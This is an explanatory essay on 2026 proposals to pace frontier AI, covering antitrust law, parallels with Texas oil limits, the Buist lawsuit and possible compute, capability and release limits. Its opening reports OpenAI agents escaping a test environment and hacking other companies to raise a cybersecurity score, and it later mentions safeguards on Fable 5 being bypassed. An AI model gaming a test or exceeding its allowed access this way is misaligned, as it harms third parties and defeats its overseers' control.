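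On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies. They did it to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training. He later told a podcast that it might be necessary to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

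A week later, staff at the leading companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted tools that could slow AI down if that ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed the letter as companies (Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

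On 12 September, Amodei asked for much more, a slowdown in AI development. According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, he had still thought in January that a slowdown was essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed. He said he changed his mind because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

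He wanted government to make other companies match Anthropic's promise to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts with much the same access as employees. He also wanted it to help companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Officials would not have to attend the companies' discussions, but they would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" to protect the companies from antitrust law (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

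Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, backed the essay the same day, Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. So did Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind. But two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 21 September OpenAI also called for US-led international technical standards, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*.

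President Trump held that AI needed no regulation, according to *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026), an opinion piece that calls him a fool for it. On 29 September, however, he and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's new official name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" (*Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*, Webindia123, 2026), and the White House was considering whether to give it legal force (*Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Open Magazine).

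None of the reported terms limits how fast a company may develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In 1929, the oil industry also failed to get federal backing for its plan to cut production, though Washington at least suggested that the states could do it instead.

In November, Amodei noted that the Accord supported steps similar to embedded evaluators, then asked for legislation. His outline has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

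### Who bears the cost of the race?

Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the July letter that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". An East Texas oil operator could have said the same in 1931. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, recalls that in 2023 the think tank Future of Life Institute called on all AI developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. None could be confident that the others would follow, and stopping alone would mostly have meant losing its position to a rival.

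The oil race and the AI race differ in who gets hurt. Most of the oil lost when Allen and Burke pumped too fast would have been their own, whereas much of the damage feared from AI companies moving too fast would fall on people who neither own the companies nor buy from them, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

Suppose that delaying every new model by a month would cost the leading AI companies $2 billion in profits. The delay would also prevent $10 billion of expected damage, of which the companies would have borne $1 billion through lawsuits and lost customers. The public may well want the delay, depending on how much customers lose by waiting. But the companies would not choose it even if they could trust each other, because they would give up $2 billion to save $1 billion. The sole owner of an oil reservoir facing the same figures would wait, because the owner would otherwise bear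 the whole $10 billion of damage.

This weakens one of the more hopeful lessons from oil. Libecap and Wiggins found that private agreements held on fields with the equivalent of fewer than five equal-sized firms. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so they may also find it easier to agree. But concentration in an oil field also made firms take into account more of the damage they did, and a single owner would take all of it into account. If all the AI companies merged into one, that company would still take into account only the tenth of the damage that fell on it. A limit the companies design for themselves is therefore likely to be too loose, even if they are sincere. Catastrophes that threaten everyone are an exception, because they would threaten the companies' executives and staff too.

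Price was also much less of a motive than in oil. Producers in East Texas asked for troops when oil was selling for less than it cost to produce. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic was preparing to go public, had just completed two profitable quarters and was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion.

But a race can be expensive even when prices don't fall. If every leading company slowed down together, each might spend less on computing without falling behind, just as Evans and Ford could both have saved money by drilling fewer wells. Amodei did not give this as a reason for pacing, but that proves little, since oilmen also had legal reasons to talk about conservation rather than money.

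A joint slowdown could also help whichever company is ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This reassures companies that fear falling behind, but a rule that slowed everyone equally would also keep the leader ahead. In November he argued that a company can do more to raise the industry's safety standards if it leads, though he admitted that leading also speeds up the field. If he is right, protecting Anthropic's lead and pursuing its safety mission would often require the same decisions, so the company's motive is hard to infer from its actions.

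### When can rivals agree to slow down?

AI companies were worried about antitrust law well before the September essay. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety cooperation the law allowed (Felstead, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but also wanted to make sure companies shared information and collaborated within the law (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

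Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a company that slows down on its own does not break it. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they condemn a few kinds, normally including agreements to restrict output, without considering the reasons for them.

Companies could do many kinds of safety work together without limiting output, such as testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and safety methods, or setting common technical standards. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025 without an antitrust exemption, but they used only models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026) suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of regulators.

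A joint pause is the hardest case. Two researchers, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test, others stop work on similar models, and all resume once they have dealt with the danger. Felstead explains that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit to it:

| Form of pause | How it works | Antitrust risk |
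|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Common auditor | Each company signs a separate contract with an auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| Formal agreement | The companies promise each other that they will stop | High, because a court could treat it as a plain restriction of output |

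Measures such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating would make a pause hold, but they are also the best evidence that the companies have made an agreement. For the same reason, the operators of the Yates oil field asked the Railroad Commission to take over their private limits on production.

Even a loose promise can raise the problem. OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could stop competing without the rival's consent, but the rival would presumably have to agree to be helped. Felstead thinks a court might see an agreement to restrict output if OpenAI ever acted on the promise. He adds that the conditions are so vague that this may never happen.

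Safety may not be much of a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more sympathetic to a pause that followed a failed test for a catastrophic risk, since most of the potential victims would have no dealings with the companies. But a ruling could take years. A company that lost would owe three times the damages proved, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

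The safest course would be for Congress to order companies to stop when their models reached specified levels of capability because, as Felstead points out, obeying a law is not a conspiracy. State-action immunity rests on similar reasoning, since it protected California's raisin growers only because the state had imposed their limits. Encouragement from officials would help much less. It did not protect the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum*, so the White House Accord would probably not protect companies that used it to agree on a slower pace.

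Short of such an order, there are several proposals for a "safe harbour", a rule that tells companies which cooperation is protected. Most of these would protect discussion about safety more than a slowdown:

| Proposal | What it would protect | Would it cover an agreement to slow down? |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research already gets the rule of reason, and its participants can limit their liability to actual damages | Only if Congress removed the Act's exclusion of output limits |
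| Exempt AI safety information, as a 2015 law does for cybersecurity threats | Sharing information about dangers | No |
| New guidelines from the Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission | Kinds of cooperation that the agencies say they would accept | Partly, since others could still sue |
| Business review by the Justice Department | One proposed project, if the department approves of it | Partly, for the same reason |

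Felstead would amend the research act narrowly, requiring output limits to address a demonstrated risk, expire after a set time and be open to review. In July 2026, Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill closer to the second proposal, since by Mills's account it would exempt only the sharing of threat information. The agencies withdrew their old guidelines in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked in its submission to that inquiry for specific guidance on AI safety and security.

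### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result. The plaintiffs are asking for triple damages, a court order against the agreement and a jury trial.

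The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer, the other executives' replies as acceptance, and Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work as confirmation. As Stan explains, the plaintiffs also use the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

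The plaintiffs would still have to prove an agreement. Executives who praise the same essay haven't necessarily promised each other anything, and Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support. Lehane's remark may matter more. The companies would have a good case under the rule of reason if they spent those weeks comparing safety tests, but they would be in much more danger of losing if they discussed when to train or release models. The subscribers would also have to show that the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable.

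As of 20 September, the lawsuit had produced only allegations. None of the companies immediately responded to the Associated Press's request for comment. In November, Amodei described Anthropic's new safety measures as "voluntary and unilateral". That description may simply be accurate, but it also carries the least antitrust risk.

The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objected to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. The Supreme Court made much the same distinction between the gasoline buyers and the raisin growers. If the lawsuit succeeded, companies that still wanted a joint slowdown would have more reason to seek a government mandate.

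### Safety rules or protection from rivals?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or its largest firms, steers regulation to its own advantage. In 2025 David Sacks, the Trump administration's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Semafor reported. In August 2026 he said Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences in America.

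A $10 million safety review would be trivial for a company with billions in revenue, but it could put a start-up with $20 million in the bank out of business. Official approval might also reassure customers that the large companies' models were the safe choice. The leading companies can strengthen the case for such a review by making AI sound more frightening.

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones, according to Fortune (2026). Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or spending, which largely addresses the worry about start-ups. But a company would lose the exemption just as it grew large enough to challenge the leaders.

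The oil record also gives reason for caution about Sacks's argument. The majors were the steadiest supporters of limits in Texas, yet small producers won exemptions so generous that some drained oil from under their larger neighbours' land. So knowing who asked for a rule doesn't settle who will gain from it. Support for pacing is wider than Sacks's accusation implies. John Schulman signed the July letter, although he is chief scientist at Thinking Machines, a start-up with good reason to fear rules that favour the leading companies. He wanted companies to start designing the tools for pacing before the government got involved.

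Other critics fear that companies will use safety as an excuse for weaker antitrust law. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until there is better leadership in Washington. The companies' conduct gives these critics some support. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint safety evaluation without an exemption, and Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. An exemption could also let companies discuss prices or release dates in talks that are supposed to be about safety.

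Felstead would reply that the threat of a lawsuit can deter even legal cooperation, and the *Buist* plaintiffs sued so quickly that the threat is hard to dismiss. But he agrees that the companies should not get a general exemption. The case for an exemption is strongest for a joint pause and weakest for discussing test results, which companies can already share with some confidence. But an exemption for a joint pause would also be the easiest to abuse, so Congress would do better to order the pause itself.

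Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and leave the industry to regulate itself. One of his examples is the embedded evaluators. Karpf reports seeing entry-level jobs at Anthropic advertised at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators do similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay, many will eventually apply to join the company. If Anthropic's backers pay them as much as its staff, they will hardly be independent. Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because the law requires it. He expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed.

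The Railroad Commission had a similar problem when it hired young engineers who expected to move on to oil companies. Amodei has a partial reply. He asked from the start that governments require other companies to admit evaluators, and in November he proposed writing that requirement into law. But the evaluators' independence would still depend on who chose and paid them and whether a regulator had to act on their findings.

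In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) goes further and objects to the whole project of building AI that can replace people, writing that "No one voted for this". Amodei had said that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. A law on pacing would give elected politicians a say in how fast companies go, and might allow more time for public debate. But it would assume that companies should keep building such AI, which is the main thing Lovely questions. Californians did get to vote on oil limits in 1932, and they rejected a law that the major companies had helped design.

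Smaller developers have a more direct commercial interest. Mills reports that critics think the calls for regulation are partly meant to strengthen the leading companies against smaller rivals, and names Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, in the same discussion. The dispute also involves open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Willison (2026), a group of companies and others signed a letter defending these models in July 2026, but Anthropic did not. A developer can't recall an open-weight model or control who uses it after release, so a rule requiring continuing control would rule out open release.

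Anthropic replied that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". It also warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks, and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the output of another company's model. Such a crackdown could make it harder for authoritarian states to copy American models, and it would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors. A safety rule that doesn't mention open models might still have much the same effect as a ban.

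### Applying the signs from Texas

The oil record suggested four signs for distinguishing protection from price support. For AI, we should look for other commercial aims besides higher prices, because companies could also gain by spending less on the race or by keeping rivals behind them.

| Sign | What the 2026 proposals show | What evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a limit | Amodei cites a security breach and AI's growing role in building AI. A fixed waiting period, however, would apply to every new frontier model, dangerous or not | An agreed measure of danger, comparable to a reservoir's pressure |
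| Who is exempt | Anthropic has supported exemptions for companies with low revenue or spending | Whether those companies' models are less dangerous |
| Whether lawmakers refuse a rule that restricts output less | Karpf cites Lina Khan's suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission enforce existing law more aggressively | Whether enforcement would remove the danger, and whether companies that want limits would support it |
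| Whether the limit ends when the hazard does | Alaga and Schuett would end a pause once the model met its safety thresholds. A waiting period would end on a set date, whether or not the model was safe | What evidence would let a company under Amodei's plan go faster |

The exemptions are the weakest evidence about motive. A revenue threshold spares small companies costs they can't afford, but a company with hardly any sales could still build a dangerous model. A threshold based on training spending tracks the danger more closely, since the most capable models have usually been expensive to train.

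In Texas, the timing of requests for limits was the most reliable sign of motive, and so far the timing of AI companies' requests suggests a concern for safety rather than profit. The July letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, though its organisers had probably started work earlier, and AI prices had not slumped. However, the requests cover only a single year, and no government limit has yet gone into force. A commercial motive would be easier to infer if the leading companies asked for tighter limits just as a cheaper rival was catching up, when no safety test had given a worse result.

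## What could an AI limit apply to?

Texas set its oil limits in barrels, and a barrel of East Texas crude was much the same whichever well it came from. The closest equivalent in AI is the arithmetic operation, because developers can count how many they use to train a model. But two companies can use the same number of operations and produce models of very different ability if one has better data or methods.

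A regulator could count other things instead. Each choice would bind different people and invite different ways around it:

| What the limit counts | Whom it binds | How firms would probably adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Chips or data centres | Owners of data centres, whatever they use them for | Buy better chips, or build and rent abroad |
| Operations in a training run | Companies that train above the cap | Find more efficient methods, or split the run |
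| A model's measured ability | Companies whose models reach the threshold | Improve in small steps, or in ways the test misses |
| Use of AI or computing power for AI research | Frontier developers, even if they release nothing | Relabel research as safety or product work |
| Public release | Companies that sell or publish models | Keep the best models for themselves |

### Chips and data centres

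Chips are the easiest of the five to count because they are physical objects and, in large numbers, need buildings and a great deal of electricity. But the same chip can be used to train a model one day and to answer customers' questions the next. A limit on chips is like a limit on how many wells an operator may own, regardless of how much oil they produce.

Texas has already temporarily halted approvals for data centres, to protect its power grid rather than to pace AI development. Such a halt stops new projects but leaves companies free to use their existing data centres or build in another state. It may slow AI development a little, just as an oil production cut made to protect a reservoir also kept oil off the market. But the reason for the halt disappears once the grid can carry the load, regardless of what AI models can do by then.

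### Training compute

A cap on training compute is closer to the danger, since it restricts the making of a model and leaves its use alone. The trouble is that an operation goes further every year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the growth in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate, if a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, an equally able one would take

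10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ

operations after t years. The table also shows a slower, threefold rate. The chip numbers are for a 90-day run on the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, assuming that each chip manages about 400 trillion useful operations a second.

| Years from now | Operations needed, sixfold gains | H100 chips needed, sixfold gains | Operations needed, threefold gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 10²⁶ |
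| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

A cap fixed at 10²⁶ operations would therefore get looser without anyone changing it. After two years of sixfold annual gains, a company could stay under the cap and train a model that would take 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations to train today. To hold the capability of permitted models steady, a regulator would have to lower the cap by about 14 percent every month. The Railroad Commission also revised its limits monthly, but buyers told it how much oil they wanted. An AI regulator would need to know how good the companies' training methods were, which is among their most closely guarded secrets.

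The sixfold rate may be too high for small training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, one technique makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient, but a run of 10²⁰ only 1.1 times as efficient. So a developer with a few hundred chips might not be able to copy everything a leading company has learned. But even at the threefold rate, the operations needed fall by almost 90 percent in two years.

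A threshold based on training compute can miss models that advance the frontier. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used far fewer, according to Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, quoted in 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in ability.

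"Most" may not include the strongest models. Vladimir Nesov guessed in a reply to a forum post (backslashN 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) that Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If so, a cap of 10²⁶ would have stopped it in 2026. But an equally able model would fit under the same cap about seven months later if the computation needed to train it fell sixfold a year.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would set a much lower cap, banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring those above 10²². It would also ban using more than 10²³ operations to further train an existing model, so that developers could not simply keep improving the models they have. At the sixfold rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the main cap in a little over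 two and a half years. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into more efficient methods. This is far more intrusive than a cap on operations because it limits what people may study, which Texas never had to do to limit oil production.

A limit could also govern when a training run starts. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by six weeks, until January. Amodei might extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by then, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

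In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is low because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is on hold. At the sixfold rate, six weeks of research would make each operation about 23 percent more productive, so the run would start late but with better methods. The delay may still be worthwhile if the company uses it to fix its security.

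### Measured ability

If operations are a poor guide to what a model can do, a regulator could try to limit ability itself. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. For each fragment of text, the loss is

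−ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. Developers average this over a large body of text. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08, and one that managed one in six would have a loss of about 1.79.

Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would adopt common limits and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Limiting loss has a clear advantage over limiting compute. Both better methods and more compute lower loss, so a company could not get around the limit by becoming more efficient.

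But loss misses the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and learns from the results. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of five models, using an index of ability that Anthropic compiles from many tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
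| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | Better than o3's | 137 |
| OpenAI o3 | Worse than GPT-4.5's | 149 |

A limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. The models' scores are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic did not test every model in the same way. Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because each company measures loss on its own text. A common limit would require them all to use the same text.

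The testing organisation METR also estimated that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as between 2022 and 2025, but ability had not sped up to match. Researchers disagree about why. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which could make their models less safe. Similarly, when Texas limited output per well, operators in East Texas drilled more wells.

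Anthropic would rather combine several measures: what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building new systems. Together these come closer to gauging danger the way reservoir pressure did in East Texas. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

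The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast AI capabilities grow. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the center could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Including inputs is useful because the center could limit computing power instead if it could not measure capabilities well enough. The center could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

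A dispute about Anthropic suggests that a growth limit would be hard to apply. The company's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is plausibly the reason. In November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from a METR investigation that the company had already crossed it. Little depended on the answer in this case, but if a legal limit had, the company could have kept the question in court for months, as oil operators did over whether their wells were causing waste.

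### Using AI to build AI

Some proposals directly limit the use of AI models to build their successors. One is Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days. It would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and an agency could lengthen it substantially.

Lifland reports that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates assume the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's wording is narrower, which a company could exploit.

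Suppose "significantly greater" means ten points higher on an index of ability. A company starts using a new model for its research every month, and each is four points better than the last. No model has to wait, yet after a year the company's models are 48 points better. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait. The third model would then be 12 points ahead and would have to wait.

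Repetition is also why a short waiting period can have a larger effect than a longer one-off delay, such as the six-week training delay. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied to every model, Lifland expects it would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks.

Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei wants the government to block models that reach certain levels of ability unless safety has improved to match. Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block a model, but expects every such decision to be contested because nobody can yet assess the risks well. A limit on the share of computing power used for research can at least be set as a number. Kaplan's disclosure also gives some support for limiting computing power, which he still regards as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though single training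 runs need less of it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to show how such a cap might work:

research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI models. If a cap halved research computing and labour stayed the same, progress would slow by about 27 percent. If AI then doubled useful labour, the regulator would have to cut computing power to 57 percent below its original level to keep progress no faster than it was before the cap. The exponents are assumptions, so these percentages are only illustrative. METR attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli's estimate is below half because he allows for the extra computing power the company probably bought to keep its more productive researchers busy. If he is right, the cap would restrict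 a major input to progress.

The hardest part is deciding what counts as research, because a company under a cap has an incentive to call its experiments safety work or product development. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They prefer to exclude certain safety research, narrow product work and running models for outside users, so that companies can spend the rest of their computing power on those activities. They would count doubtful cases as research, and would drop the exceptions for safety and product work if inspectors couldn't apply them.

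They also treat work that uses little computing power as negligible. That is reasonable for the industry as it is now, but a cap would give researchers a reason to look for experiments that need less computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has some figures that a regulator could start from. It covers how the company allocates its computing power, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee that work.

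### Permission to release a model

A release rule is simpler because it applies at a definite moment. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would give the Trump administration's existing approach a legal basis. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, and the commerce secretary could block dangerous releases. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

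None of the three is law. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office promises that the SAFE AI Act would include emergency authority to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger". That part would take effect almost at once, but most of the rest would take 18 months. At the sixfold rate, training methods would become about 15 times more efficient in that time, so any limit that Congress set as a number of operations would be out of date before it applied.

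All three bills leave stronger state laws in place. Amodei wants federal law to do the same in most areas, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company might then face one state's limit measured in operations and another's measured in test scores. Anthropic, Amodei's company, had earlier circulated a weaker bill of its own. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that this bill would arguably have made a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was.

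The government stopped a deployment in June 2026. Anthropic considered its Mythos models too dangerous for general release because they were so good at hacking. On 9 June it launched Fable 5, a version with safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models, according to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026). The department then imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

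The controls banned foreign nationals from using the models, without setting a limit on operations or ability. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can be an export even inside the United States, so Anthropic treated the order as a ban on the models and withdrew them. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review.

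The episode shows that the government can stop a release even faster than Governor Sterling's troops shut the East Texas wells, but it is a poor template for pacing AI development. Jassy had told the Treasury secretary that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, yet the controls applied to only one company, and its rivals could keep selling their models. The controls also restricted only who could use two existing models, so they did not stop anyone from training the next one.

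Anthropic has since voluntarily stopped releasing new advanced models to the general public until its safeguards catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model is markedly more capable than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. The pause applies only to releases, so it does not stop Anthropic from using the November model to help build its next one.

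### Splitting and sharing a limit

Most of these proposals limit each run, model or company separately, so nobody has to divide up a national total. That makes sense if the danger comes from the single most capable model. But the overall speed of AI research depends on the total computing power that all the companies put into it. A limit on that total would have to be divided into shares, as the limit on the East Texas field was, and quotas per well showed how badly such a division can work.

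A company could get around a cap of 10²⁶ operations per training run by training a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, declaring the run finished, and starting another run from that model. Nesov thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic probably already extend the training of older models, for ordinary commercial reasons. To close this gap, a regulator would have to count every operation that went into a model, including those spent on the earlier models it was built from.

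The company could still train several separate models, each under the cap, but it would gain much less than an oil operator gained from extra wells. A new East Texas well in September 1931 received a full quota, and its oil sold for the same price as oil from any other well. But ten models trained with 10²⁵ operations each would usually be less capable than one trained with 10²⁶.

Equal quotas for each company would recreate the Texas problem almost exactly. Suppose a regulator allows 100 units of research computing in total and gives four companies 25 each. If one of them sets up a fifth company that is independent only on paper, each share falls to 20, but the company that set it up now controls 40. The others would soon do the same. To prevent this, the regulator would have to treat companies as one if they had the same owners or shared their models. Exemptions for small developers would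 need the same test, or a large company could pay an exempt one to do its research.

A limit set as a percentage has a different weakness, because it allows more research as companies buy more chips. In the AI Futures Project's example, a company could use at most 5 percent of its computing power for unrestricted research. A company with a million chips could use 50,000 of them, and if it bought another million, it could use 100,000. Total research could double without anyone breaking the rule. The company would have to find outside users for 70 percent of the new chips, which would restrain it somewhat. But if demand for AI kept growing, the regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage, much as the Railroad Commission did while the number of East Texas wells grew.

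A fixed national total would raise the question of what newcomers get. Several answers are possible, and each favours somebody:

| How to set shares | Who gains | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| By past use | Established companies | Companies would increase their use before the rule began |
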